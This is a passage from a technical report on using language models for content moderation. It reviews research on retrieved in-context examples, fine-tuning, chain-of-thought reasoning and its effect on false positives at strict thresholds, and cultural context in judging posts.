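For the first row, the top of the fraction is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8, and the bottom is 3×3 = 9. If the prompt has room for two examples, the software picks the ones about the striker and the corner flag. Together they show the important difference between mocking a player and mocking another member.

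Wu and colleagues compared this method with random choice and with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share. On the yes-or-no task, both kinds of retrieval beat random choice, most clearly with eight examples or fewer, and the gap was smaller with 32 examples. On the task with 13 categories, both stayed well ahead of random choice at every number of examples, and embeddings did as well as BM25 or slightly better. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) also found that similar examples beat random ones, and that adding more random examples often made detection worse.

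Zhang and colleagues built a single filter for toxic comments, spam and negative reviews. Similar examples worked better than random ones when the prompt had few examples, but random ones worked better as the number grew. Llama's best F1 was 0.918 with 192 random examples and 0.863 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that variety matters more than similarity once a prompt has plenty of examples, though they did not test this. Adding definitions of the harmful categories to the prompt raised the F1 from 0.918 to 0.934, mainly by reducing false positives.

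### What the labels contribute

The labels matter as much as the texts. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from the 32 examples they gave Mistral, the false positive rate rose from 8% to 42%, and F1 fell below its score with no examples. The model apparently could not infer the rule from the texts alone and tended to classify everything as illicit.

The study also tested whether the label words matter by swapping "illicit" and "benign", or by replacing them with symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 examples, the model relied on the usual meanings of the words, so it did badly with both swapped labels and symbols. With about 32 or more, it followed the examples, and the unusual labels worked as well as the originals or slightly better. When there were 13 categories instead of two, meaningful names such as "gambling" worked best at every number of examples tested. A platform that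 uses internal codes for its rules should probably use plain names in the prompt instead.

Past decisions can also be wrong. *Learn to Select* (2025) points out that in badly labelled data, the example most similar to a new post may have the wrong label. The paper's method therefore selects examples by comparing likely labels as well as meaning.

The mix of labels among the examples also affects the model's output. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes majority-label bias, in which a model favours whichever label appears most often in the examples. According to *BiasICL* (2025), recent work suggests that newer models may be less prone to it. Balancing the labels is an easy precaution. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of a software engineering task, treats balance as a constraint that works with any selection method. For a prompt with four examples, for instance,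 the method picks the two best positives and the two best negatives.

The evidence on whether balance helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested selecting examples by similarity, with and without balance. On text messages, where only 13% of the pool was spam, the balanced versions did best, and Llama was erratic without balance. Bonagiri and colleagues made the same comparison on video titles and generally got better results without forcing a balance.

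One possible reason is that the labels of the closest examples are evidence of the new item's label. If seven of the eight most similar videos were harmful, the new one probably is too, and forcing a four-four split removes that evidence. This works only if the pool contains enough examples of both classes, which was true of the video data but not the spam data. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama also did badly without balance on toxic comments, where half the pool was toxic.

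### The order of the examples

Wu and colleagues shuffled the same examples repeatedly and measured how much F1 changed. On the yes-or-no task, the standard deviation was 0.048 with eight examples, 0.015 with 16 and 0.006 with 64. With eight examples, order alone can easily move F1 by five points in either direction, as much as many of the improvements researchers report. On the 13-category task, the standard deviation stayed between about 0.013 and 0.018.

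Grouping the illicit examples together and the benign ones together did more harm, lowering accuracy when the prompt had 32 or more examples. The last group, just before the new text, had the most influence, an effect called recency bias. The model flagged many more benign texts when the illicit examples came last and far fewer when the benign ones did, though the second order risked missing illicit texts.

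Mixing the labels avoids the worst of this. Another common choice is to put the most similar example last, which helped the GPT models but not Mistral or Llama in Bonagiri and colleagues' tests. An operator can also estimate a model's lean towards one label and adjust the probabilities to correct for it. Retrieval makes this harder because each post comes with different examples and so possibly a different lean, and *Surprise Calibration* notes that making a separate estimate for every post takes a lot of computation.

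### Categories missing from the examples

New kinds of violation appear before anyone has labelled them. Wu and colleagues simulated this by giving Mistral 64 random examples, half of them benign, and leaving out one illicit category at a time. They then tested the model only on texts from the missing category. These are some of the shares it caught:

| Category | No examples | Examples of other categories only | Examples including this category |
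|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 51% | 88% | 94% |
| Data theft | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| Weapons | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Surrogacy | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Illegal marketing | 73% | 63% | 92% |

For seven of the 12 categories, performance fell by less than six percentage points when the category was left out of the examples. The model evidently learned something about illicit selling in general from examples of drug and gambling adverts. Surrogacy adverts have less in common with the rest, and the model did better on illegal marketing with no examples at all. Examples of other violations may have narrowed what it treated as a violation.

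These figures measure only recall, since every text in each test was illicit. On benign texts, accuracy fell from 88% without examples to 84% with them, so some of the gain in recall probably came from flagging more texts overall.

In a related test, the researchers asked the model to name the illegal activity in each text in its own words, and a second step grouped the 2,909 resulting names. This produced eight categories that the original lists lacked, including usury and software piracy. The method could be an easy way for a moderation team to find out which examples to collect next.

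### Examples compared with fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. The table compares this fine-tuning with putting 200 retrieved examples in the prompt on the yes-or-no task. For each amount of training data, it shows the best fine-tuning result from one to three passes through the data.

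| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examples in the prompt | 93.8% | 94.7% | 5.8% | 0.943 |
| Fine-tuning on 280 texts | 76.9% | 97.5% | 30.1% | 0.854 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,120 texts | 85.8% | 98.7% | 15.7% | 0.917 |
| Fine-tuning on 4,480 texts | 91.7% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.952 |

With little data, putting examples in the prompt clearly works better than fine-tuning. With 4,480 texts, fine-tuning has a slightly higher F1, and it misses fewer violations but wrongly flags more posts. At these error rates, if 200 of 10,000 posts were violations, the prompted model would miss about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 570 posts, while the fine-tuned model would miss two or three and wrongly flag about 810. Which is better depends on how serious the violations are and how many moderators are available to check flags.

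The researchers describe this as comparable performance with 22 times fewer labelled examples, which is true of each prompt. But the software chose the 200 examples separately for each text, apparently from the same 4,480 labelled texts used for fine-tuning. If so, both methods needed the same labelling, and prompting saved only the training. In their tests, prompting with 32 to 64 examples matched fine-tuning on 280 or 560 texts, which is better evidence that a small platform can start with few labels.

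On the 13-category task, prompting with 64 retrieved examples outperformed fine-tuning on all 5,200 training texts. Fine-tuning was also sensitive to its settings. For example, a third pass through the 4,480 texts lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.918. Prompting doesn't require choosing a number of training passes, but the model must process all the examples again for every post, which makes it slower than a small trained classifier.

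Zhang and colleagues compared putting examples in Llama's prompt with an older approach, fine-tuning a BERT classifier separately for toxicity, spam and sentiment. BERT's average F1 was 0.959, and Llama's was 0.970 with balanced, similar examples. Both scores are so high that the datasets may be too easy to show much difference.

### The test on 200,000 real texts

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral beyond balanced test sets. They ran it with 32 retrieved examples on 100,000 unlabelled search results and 100,000 unlabelled tweets, then checked 1,000 random predictions from each source by hand.

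On search results, the prompted model's F1 was 0.84, close to that of a classifier built for search data. On Twitter, its recall was 92% but its precision was only 69%, and a classifier trained on Twitter data made fewer false flags. The study's headline accuracy of 92.6% comes from a separate, balanced mix of texts from both sources. On that mix, the search classifier was 73% accurate and the Twitter classifier 83%, but each was built for only half of the texts. The prompted model performs adequately on both sources without retraining.

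Of the tweets that only the prompted model flagged, 62% were illicit or borderline, compared with 46% of those that only the Twitter classifier flagged. The researchers recommend using the prompted model to find new or disguised adverts, which people then check and use to train faster classifiers. Given the model's precision on Twitter, removing posts automatically based on its output alone would be hard to justify.

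### Examples compared with detailed rules

ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, allows a direct comparison with written rules. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, keeping only the one-sentence label descriptions. They chose ten examples for each of nine harmful labels, plus ten safe posts, in three ways:

- **Random:** any ten posts with the label.
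- **Typical:** the ten posts closest to the average vector of all posts with the label. Every prompt uses the same ones.
- **Most similar:** the ten posts with the label that are closest to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. On the random posts, where violations are rare, they compared with the full written policy as follows:

| | F1 with the policy | F1 with typical examples | Precision with examples | Recall with examples |
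|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Gemini performed almost the same with examples as with rules. GPT-5.6 reached a similar F1 but caught far more violations (its recall with the policy was 0.58), with somewhat lower precision. Gemma was the only open-weight model to handle examples well. Others, such as the Qwen models, did worse with examples than with rules.

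When the written policy and the examples led to different answers, the policy was usually right. Among the posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma labeled 27 safe when given the policy but unsafe when given examples instead. Human annotators had judged 22 of these safe. Many were mild insults or political comments, which the policy's exceptions cover, but the examples showed only violations.

Examples were also much more expensive, because many contained images. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical examples. With GPT-5.6, the cost rose from $63 to about $2,000. Gemma slowed from 49 posts a minute to about ten. Using the examples most similar to each post cost even more, $494 with Gemini, partly because they change with every post, whereas the system can process a fixed set once and reuse the result.

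These results favour written rules for a platform that has them. The researchers did not test detailed rules and examples together because the prompts would have been too long. Adding a few text-only examples of hard cases to a full policy would add little length and might work better than rules or examples alone.

### Why similar examples helped in one study and hurt in the other

The most similar examples did worst on ModerationBench. Averaged over ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar. Llama 4 flagged 49% of the random posts and 31% of posts by organisations such as news outlets and universities. Gemini never flagged more than 6% of the random posts.

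The two studies used different models and content, so the cause is uncertain. The benign examples are a likely explanation, though neither team tested this. Half the examples in Wu and colleagues' pool were benign and came from the same platforms as the illicit ones. The search selected the closest examples regardless of label, so the prompt for a benign text could include similar benign examples.

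On ModerationBench, it mostly could not. Prompts for the commercial models contained 90 violations and ten safe posts, all ten from organisations' accounts. For the open-weight models, the researchers split the labels into three groups and ran each model once per group. Each prompt had 20 to 40 violations and ten safe posts, and the researchers flagged a post if any run returned "unsafe".

Without the post about the striker in the football pool, the closest examples to "Our keeper has the reflexes of a fridge" are two insults, with similarities of 0.73 and 0.67. The only acceptable example left is the notice about kick-off time, with a similarity of 0. Every example that resembles the new post is therefore a violation, so the examples support flagging it.

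The imbalance alone does not explain the result, since the prompts with random and typical examples had the same proportions but led to fewer wrong flags. Similarity seems to worsen the effect of the imbalance. Typical violations look different from an ordinary post, and that contrast may help the model classify the post as safe. Harmful examples that closely match the post remove this contrast, while the safe examples remain as different from the post as before.

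Majumdar and colleagues suggest that close matches lead models to copy surface features, such as a swear word, instead of considering whether the rule applies. This explanation fits the same pattern, but they did not test it either. Wrong "rude" flags rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones.

Mislabelled examples may also have contributed. The examples came from the same stream of Bluesky decisions as the moderated test posts, and the researchers judged about one in six of those test posts safe. A mislabelled example probably does more harm when it closely resembles the post under review. The test sets also differ. Wu and colleagues compared selection methods on texts that were half illicit, and extra false flags lower F1 much less on such a set than when 97% of posts are acceptable.

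Adding acceptable posts by ordinary users to the Bluesky pool and rerunning the test could settle much of this. Until then, a platform that retrieves similar examples should store the posts that moderators reviewed and left up, as well as those they acted on.

### Changing the examples as needs change

Because examples are only text, an operator or even a single user can change them at any time. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is enough to personalise a filter. They removed all toxic comments from the examples, leaving only spam and negative reviews, then asked the model to block toxic comments as a new category. With enough spam and negative-review examples, the model blocked over 98% of toxic comments without any toxic examples in the prompt. When there were only a few, adding one or two toxic examples made a large difference.

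Unblocking a category was harder. The researchers labelled a few toxic comments "benign" to represent a user who did not mind them. One or two were enough when the prompt contained few other examples, but they lost their effect as the number of ordinary harmful examples grew. Eight relabelled comments, together with a sentence in the prompt defining toxicity as acceptable, brought the success rate to about 99% even among 128 other examples. Detection of spam and negative reviews did not get worse in either test.

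Google uses the same flexibility to deal with new violations in advertising. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (2025) describes a system that gives an LLM relevant examples, along with some reasoning about them. The system lets Google start enforcing against a new pattern within days. Li, Xiao and colleagues report that it recognises known violations and generalises to new ones better than traditional models do.

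*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that uses past cases instead of an LLM to make the final decision. A model first summarises each post and extracts the suspicious passages. The software then finds the 16 most similar past cases by cosine similarity, and these vote on the label. Each case votes only if its similarity to the new post meets that case's own threshold. Cases with subtler violations have higher thresholds, which limits wrong flags. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

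When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the models. In the team's test collection of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, one policy change altered 10,000 labels, whereas a written rule might have needed only one edited sentence. The system also depends on a summarising model that the team trained on 100,000 annotated posts, although it needs no further training. Anyone who relies on a library of past cases has to protect it, since corrupted examples can change decisions.

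New examples from the platform being moderated do not always help. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, first with 48 examples from public datasets and then with 48 from Mastodon. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.77, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 22%. The researchers suspect that the Mastodon examples were too messy for the model to infer why each had its label.

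They then added to every Mastodon example a short reason written by another LLM, which had been given the correct label. The false positive rate dropped to 2% and F1 rose to 0.88, although recall fell from 84% to 80%. The reasons may have made the examples clearer, as the researchers believe, but the new format also required the model to give a reason before its label, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

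## Asking the model to reason before it decides

A model can also write its own reasons, whether or not the prompt contains examples. The reasoning has to come before the label, because an explanation written afterwards cannot change the label.

### The steps of a chain-of-thought prompt

The football forum's prompt asked only for one sentence about the post's target. A fuller chain-of-thought prompt sets out several steps. Suppose a member writes, "Anyone who still rates our manager after Saturday needs their head examined."

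| Step | Question in the prompt | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what is the post about? | Members who still support the manager. It names nobody. |
| Meaning | What does it mean in plain words? | Supporting the manager is foolish. The remark about heads is a common exaggeration. |
| Relevant rule | Which rule might it break? | The ban on insulting another member. |
| Exceptions | Does anything in the policy allow it? | Members may criticise an argument as harshly as they like, and the post attacks an opinion. |
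| Verdict | Does it break the rules? | No. |

The post is borderline because calling an opinion mad comes close to calling its holders mad. If it were a reply to a member who had just praised the manager, it would look much more like a personal insult. The model can use that context only if the prompt includes the conversation.

Writing out the steps affects the label because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. When the model predicts the label, the exception for harsh criticism is already in that input. But a mistake in the reasoning carries forward in the same way. If the first step wrongly names the target as "another member", the later steps will probably build on that and end in a "Yes".

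### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Any model that follows instructions can respond to a chain-of-thought prompt. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are trained further to work through a problem before answering, even if the prompt does not ask for it. Operators can shorten or turn off the reasoning in many of these models. Developers fine-tune some safety classifiers on moderation decisions with the reasoning written out, so the classifiers learn both the format and a particular idea of what is harmful.

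An operator who uses only prompts can choose between the first two types. Much of the research on reasoning in moderation studies fine-tuned classifiers, and the results do not always apply to prompted models.

### Early tests on hate speech

The first well-known system of this kind was HateGuard, described in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Major events produce new waves of hate, with targets and slurs that rarely appear in a classifier's training data. HateGuard prompts GPT-4 to consider whether a post mentions a target group, contains derogatory terms, directs those terms at the group, and incites hatred before deciding whether the post is hateful. When a new wave begins, the system finds the new targets and derogatory terms in sample posts and adds them to the prompt, without retraining the model.

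The researchers tested HateGuard on tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine. They reported improvements of 22% to 83% over existing tools, almost certainly in relative terms (a rise from 0.48 to 0.88, for example, is an 83% improvement). HateGuard combined reasoning with an up-to-date list of targets and terms, so this comparison does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

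Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, came closer to isolating it. They tested GPT-3.5 with four prompts on 2,000 English posts, half of them hate speech. One prompt contained ten labelled examples, and another added a short explanation of each label to the same ten, typically naming the group under attack and the offending words. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

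| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 37% |
| Question with a definition of hate speech | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Ten examples | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Ten examples with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 24% |

Adding reasoning to the examples halved the wrong flags and barely lowered recall. But as in the Mastodon test, the explanations also made the examples more informative, so the model's own reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Even the best prompt flagged about a quarter of the acceptable posts. On a platform where 2% of posts are violations, its precision would be under 8%.

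The result did not hold in Chinese. On 1,000 comments from the social network Weibo, half of them sexist, the chain-of-thought prompt had the highest precision of the four (0.86) but the lowest recall (0.21). A prompt with ten examples and no reasoning had a recall of 0.42. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reasoning steps, which were in English, may have confused the model. The model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but an operator should still test a reasoning prompt separately in each language.

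### Recall when few wrong flags are allowed

A platform that can tolerate few wrong flags will set a high threshold. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning can hurt performance at such thresholds. They ran each model with and without reasoning on nine sets of chatbot conversations, asking it to label a user's request or a chatbot's response safe or unsafe. They took scores from the probabilities of the label tokens, raised the threshold until the model wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, and measured the remaining recall.

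Their most striking result comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned for safety classification, using training data that included written reasoning:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
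| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |

If 200 of 10,000 posts are violations, a 1% false positive rate means 98 acceptable posts are wrongly flagged. At the recall in the table, the model would catch 80 violations without reasoning and about 28 with it. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning would catch about 154 violations but wrongly flag about 1,500 acceptable posts.

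The gain in accuracy was uneven too. Reasoning raised accuracy on six of the nine test sets and lowered it on three. The largest drop was from 83% to 71% on HarmBench, a set of chatbot responses to harmful requests.

### Why a stricter threshold does not remove confident errors

Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave many texts a score between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues had seen the same effect at Meta.

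Suppose a platform allows ten wrong flags per 1,000 acceptable posts. Without reasoning, a model gives 30 acceptable posts scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and most violations score higher. A threshold of 0.9 removes the wrong flags and keeps most of the correct ones. With reasoning, the same 30 posts might score above 0.99, and so might the violations. To get down to ten wrong flags, the platform would then have to raise the threshold so far that it missed most violations. The post about the manager might score 0.55 without reasoning, which marks it as doubtful. If the reasoning misidentifies the post's target, the score might be 0.99, with no sign that the case was close.

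To see how this confidence builds up, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one safe text, it climbed from 9% to 99%. The average over all the safe texts that the model ended up flagging also rose steadily. Some rise was inevitable, because they had selected texts where the final answer was "unsafe". But a text only needed a final probability above 50% to be selected, and the average ended close to 100%.

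*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found an even more extreme case, in which a reasoning classifier gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A classifier trained to give only a label had scores that matched its actual accuracy to within about 4 percentage points on average.

Reasoning may also change few verdicts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared small classifiers, with 1.24 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained with and without reasoning from the same base model. Reasoning gave no measurable gain in accuracy and took about 100 times as much computation. It overturned the model's first verdict on only about 5% of texts and otherwise mostly justified it. Larger models may benefit more from reasoning, so this finding applies mainly to classifiers small enough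 to run on a phone or a robot.

### Results without fine-tuning

The fall from 40.0% to 13.8% is for a fine-tuned classifier. Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models zero-shot, which is closer to what an operator would do with a prompt. The last three in the table are reasoning models, but the researchers turned off the models' reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer.

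| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
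| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell in all eight models when they reasoned first. It fell by only about two points in two of the ordinary models, but by 17 to 24 points in the reasoning models. Accuracy hardly changed except in the smallest model, which did little better than chance without reasoning. On this evidence, asking a capable model to reason helps little with a simple safe-or-unsafe question.

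Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's recall at 1% from 31.8% to 40.0% without reasoning, but lowered it from 29.5% to 13.8% with reasoning. Most of the gap in the headline result therefore came from fine-tuning, and an operator who only prompts the same model should expect a much smaller gap.

Reasoning corrected many wrong flags at the default threshold. The prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others. Overall accuracy still fell slightly, so the model must have missed more of the unsafe texts. An operator who wants fewer wrong flags and has no access to scores might accept those extra misses.

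In these tests, the models had to judge whether a text was safe or unsafe without any rules in the prompt, so they had no definitions or exceptions to reason through. This limits what the results show about moderation by policy. In Chegini and colleagues' other task, the models checked whether an answer agreed with a reference document, which gave them something specific to compare. Reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy more on this task, from 81.4% to 85.8%, but its average recall at 1% still fell, from 51.8% to 39.2%.

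On one set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. At the default threshold, the model had wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the correct answers in that set, so few confident errors limited recall at the stricter threshold. Reasoning seems to be safe at a strict threshold when it produces few false positives at the default one. An operator can check this on labelled posts before deciding whether to use reasoning.

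### Combining the two modes

Chegini and colleagues' main remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores with equal weight. This can restore differences in score that reasoning had removed. For example, two posts might both score 0.98 with reasoning but 0.40 and 0.95 without it. Their averages would be 0.69 and about 0.97.

On the COVID-19 questions, averaging the two modes gave a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, better than either mode alone. For the five ordinary models on the safety task, the average's accuracy was close to that of the better mode or slightly above it. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters rose to 82.2%, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. For three of the five models, the average had higher recall than either mode alone, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Combining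 the modes therefore avoids most of the loss in recall from reasoning, but on this task it is little better than leaving reasoning out, and it takes slightly more computation than reasoning alone.

A simpler remedy is to add one sentence telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. When the models reasoned first, this raised recall at 1% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Both models still did better overall without reasoning.

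Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. With reasoning, QwQ's average recall across the nine test sets at a 1% false-positive rate was 15.5% using stated confidence and 16.8% using token probabilities. Without reasoning, it was 10.0% using stated confidence and 30.6% using token probabilities. On several test sets, stated confidence gave a recall of zero. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, so many posts share a rating and no threshold can separate them. An operator whose provider hides token probabilities therefore has less control over wrong flags than a five-point or hundred-point scale suggests.

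### Reasoning that skims the policy

Even when the prompt contains a policy, the model's reasoning may ignore parts of it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) argue in *LPG* that models using free-form reasoning tend to skim the policy and rely instead on what they learned about harm in training. Given the post about the manager, such a model might write that mocking people's mental health is harmful and flag the post without considering the forum's exception for harsh criticism.

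Li and colleagues tested how closely models follow the supplied rules by deleting only the rule that a text had broken. The text then complied with the policy, so a model that had called it a violation should have changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, was right on 64% of these texts without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version was right on 36%, even though its developers had trained it to apply rules from the prompt.

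They also shuffled the rules, which should not change the verdict. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict 80% of the time without reasoning and 89% of the time with it. GuardReasoner, a classifier fine-tuned on written reasoning about fixed categories of harm, did so only 66% of the time.

These results support the worry that models fall back on prior beliefs, but they do not show that reasoning causes this. Free-form reasoning made the general-purpose model's verdicts depend more on the supplied rules, and GuardReasoner's poor result could come from its training on fixed categories. Both tests require only editing the policy, so an operator can run them on any moderation prompt.

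### Giving the reasoning a structure

Li and colleagues have the model reason in a fixed order. It first works out what the person is trying to do, then picks out the relevant rules and checks each one. Finally, it gives a verdict and, for unsafe text, the numbers of the rules broken, so that every flag can be traced to a particular part of the policy. Considering intent separately from the rules is meant to catch harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals.

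Writing all this out is slow, so LPG compresses the first two stages. The model passes ten sets of internal numbers back into itself in place of written words and then writes only the verdict. To teach it this, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 examples, with structured reasoning supplied by a larger model. The table averages two benchmarks that supply a policy with each text:

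| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form reasoning | 71.1% | 0.65 | 8.38 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 76.7% | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| LPG, 4B | 84.5% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The two Qwen rows show that reasoning can help a lot when there are rules to apply. Most of the gain came from DynaBench, where each text has nearly 14 rules on average. F1 there rose from 0.27 to 0.55, although accuracy rose by only two points. Without reasoning, the model had missed most of the violations.

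LPG's lead over DynaGuard comes almost entirely from the GuardSet-X benchmark, where it scored 96.9% against 81.7%. LPG had trained on other examples from the same collection. On DynaBench, which both models had trained on, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard 71.8%.

Comparing versions of LPG shows more clearly what the reasoning adds. A version trained on the same data without reasoning steps was 68.1% accurate on DynaBench. The version with compressed reasoning reached 72.2% in 0.87 seconds per text, and the one that writes its reasoning out in full reached about 73.1% in roughly 4.2 seconds. Structured reasoning therefore adds about four or five percentage points, and compression keeps most of that gain at about a fifth of the delay. With compression, though, moderators can see which rule the model cited but not the reasoning that led to it.

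The compression requires training, but an operator could put the three stages in an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues' results come from trained models, so the gain from a prompt alone could be smaller. The instruction to select relevant rules also needs care, because a model that misses an exception at that stage will not apply it later.

### Reasoning only on hard cases

Most posts are easy to judge, so reasoning about all of them wastes time. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when reasoning is worthwhile. AdaGuard, developed at the bank Capital One, receives a text and a list of policies. For each policy, it predicts whether the decision will be hard and writes out reasoning only if so. The operator can also turn reasoning on or off for every policy.

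During training, whenever the model chose to reason, the system also generated a verdict without reasoning and compared the two to test whether reasoning had helped. The model received the largest reward when reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when it had made a correct verdict wrong. Without this comparison, the model soon learned to reason about almost everything.

The researchers measured F1 and delay on five public safety benchmarks and their own set of unfamiliar policies. They also tested Gemma 4, a larger general-purpose model, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at three levels of reasoning:

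| Model | F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 0.893 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 0.897 | 11.55 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 0.903 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 0.903 | 3.91 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 0.905 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 0.900 | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 0.820 | 62.97 |

Reasoning only on hard cases took about a third less time than reasoning on every case and was slightly more accurate. Compared with no reasoning, it raised F1 by one point but nearly tripled the delay, which many platforms would not find worthwhile. Gemma 4 matched AdaGuard's best F1 in about half the time with only a prompt, though it needs more memory.

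More reasoning did not help gpt-oss-safeguard either. Its F1 fell slightly from low to medium reasoning effort and by eight points from medium to high, with lower scores on all six test sets. Responses that ran too long to finish may explain some of the eight-point drop, but the cause is not clear from the scores alone.

Reasoning helped more than average on the hard policies, where it raised F1 by seven to nine points both before AdaGuard's training and after its first stage. It made little difference on the easy ones. Near the end of training, when AdaGuard chose to reason, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time but changed a right one to a wrong one about 17% of the time. A few of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model can give different verdicts when run twice on the same hard case.

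Another model generated AdaGuard's test policies by the same process as its training policies, so real policies may be harder. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also measured F1, not recall at a strict false positive rate, so their results don't show whether selective reasoning avoids confident errors.

An operator can try a similar approach without training a model. The software first gets a score without reasoning, then asks for reasoning only if the score falls in a middle band, such as 0.3 to 0.7. SingGuard, another 2026 system that Kazemi Rad and colleagues describe, also uses the model's confidence to decide when to reason. This keeps the delay low for most posts, but if the model confidently misjudges a post at the first step, it never reasons about that post.

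## Adding cultural and linguistic context

Reasoning cannot make up for missing facts. If a model has not learned how Scottish football fans use "numpty", it can check a post's target, the rules and the exceptions and still wrongly classify the post as an insult to another member. The operator can put the missing fact in the prompt, as the football forum did with its note on the word.

### Why one sentence can be abuse in one place and harmless in another

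Reclaimed slurs show most clearly why cultural context matters, because a word that outsiders use to demean a group may express pride or friendship between its members. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight LLM systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post, judging the slur as if the author belonged to the group, which the text alone often does not reveal. None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

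Local history can also change how a sentence reads. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, showed translated Korean comments to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. Both thought a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" was offensive, but Korean annotators had found it acceptable. In Korea, the phrase "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who served Japanese colonial rule, and they are widely condemned there. Neither student understood another comment that mentioned a television comedy show, which is a common joke in Korea meaning that real events have become more absurd than comedy.

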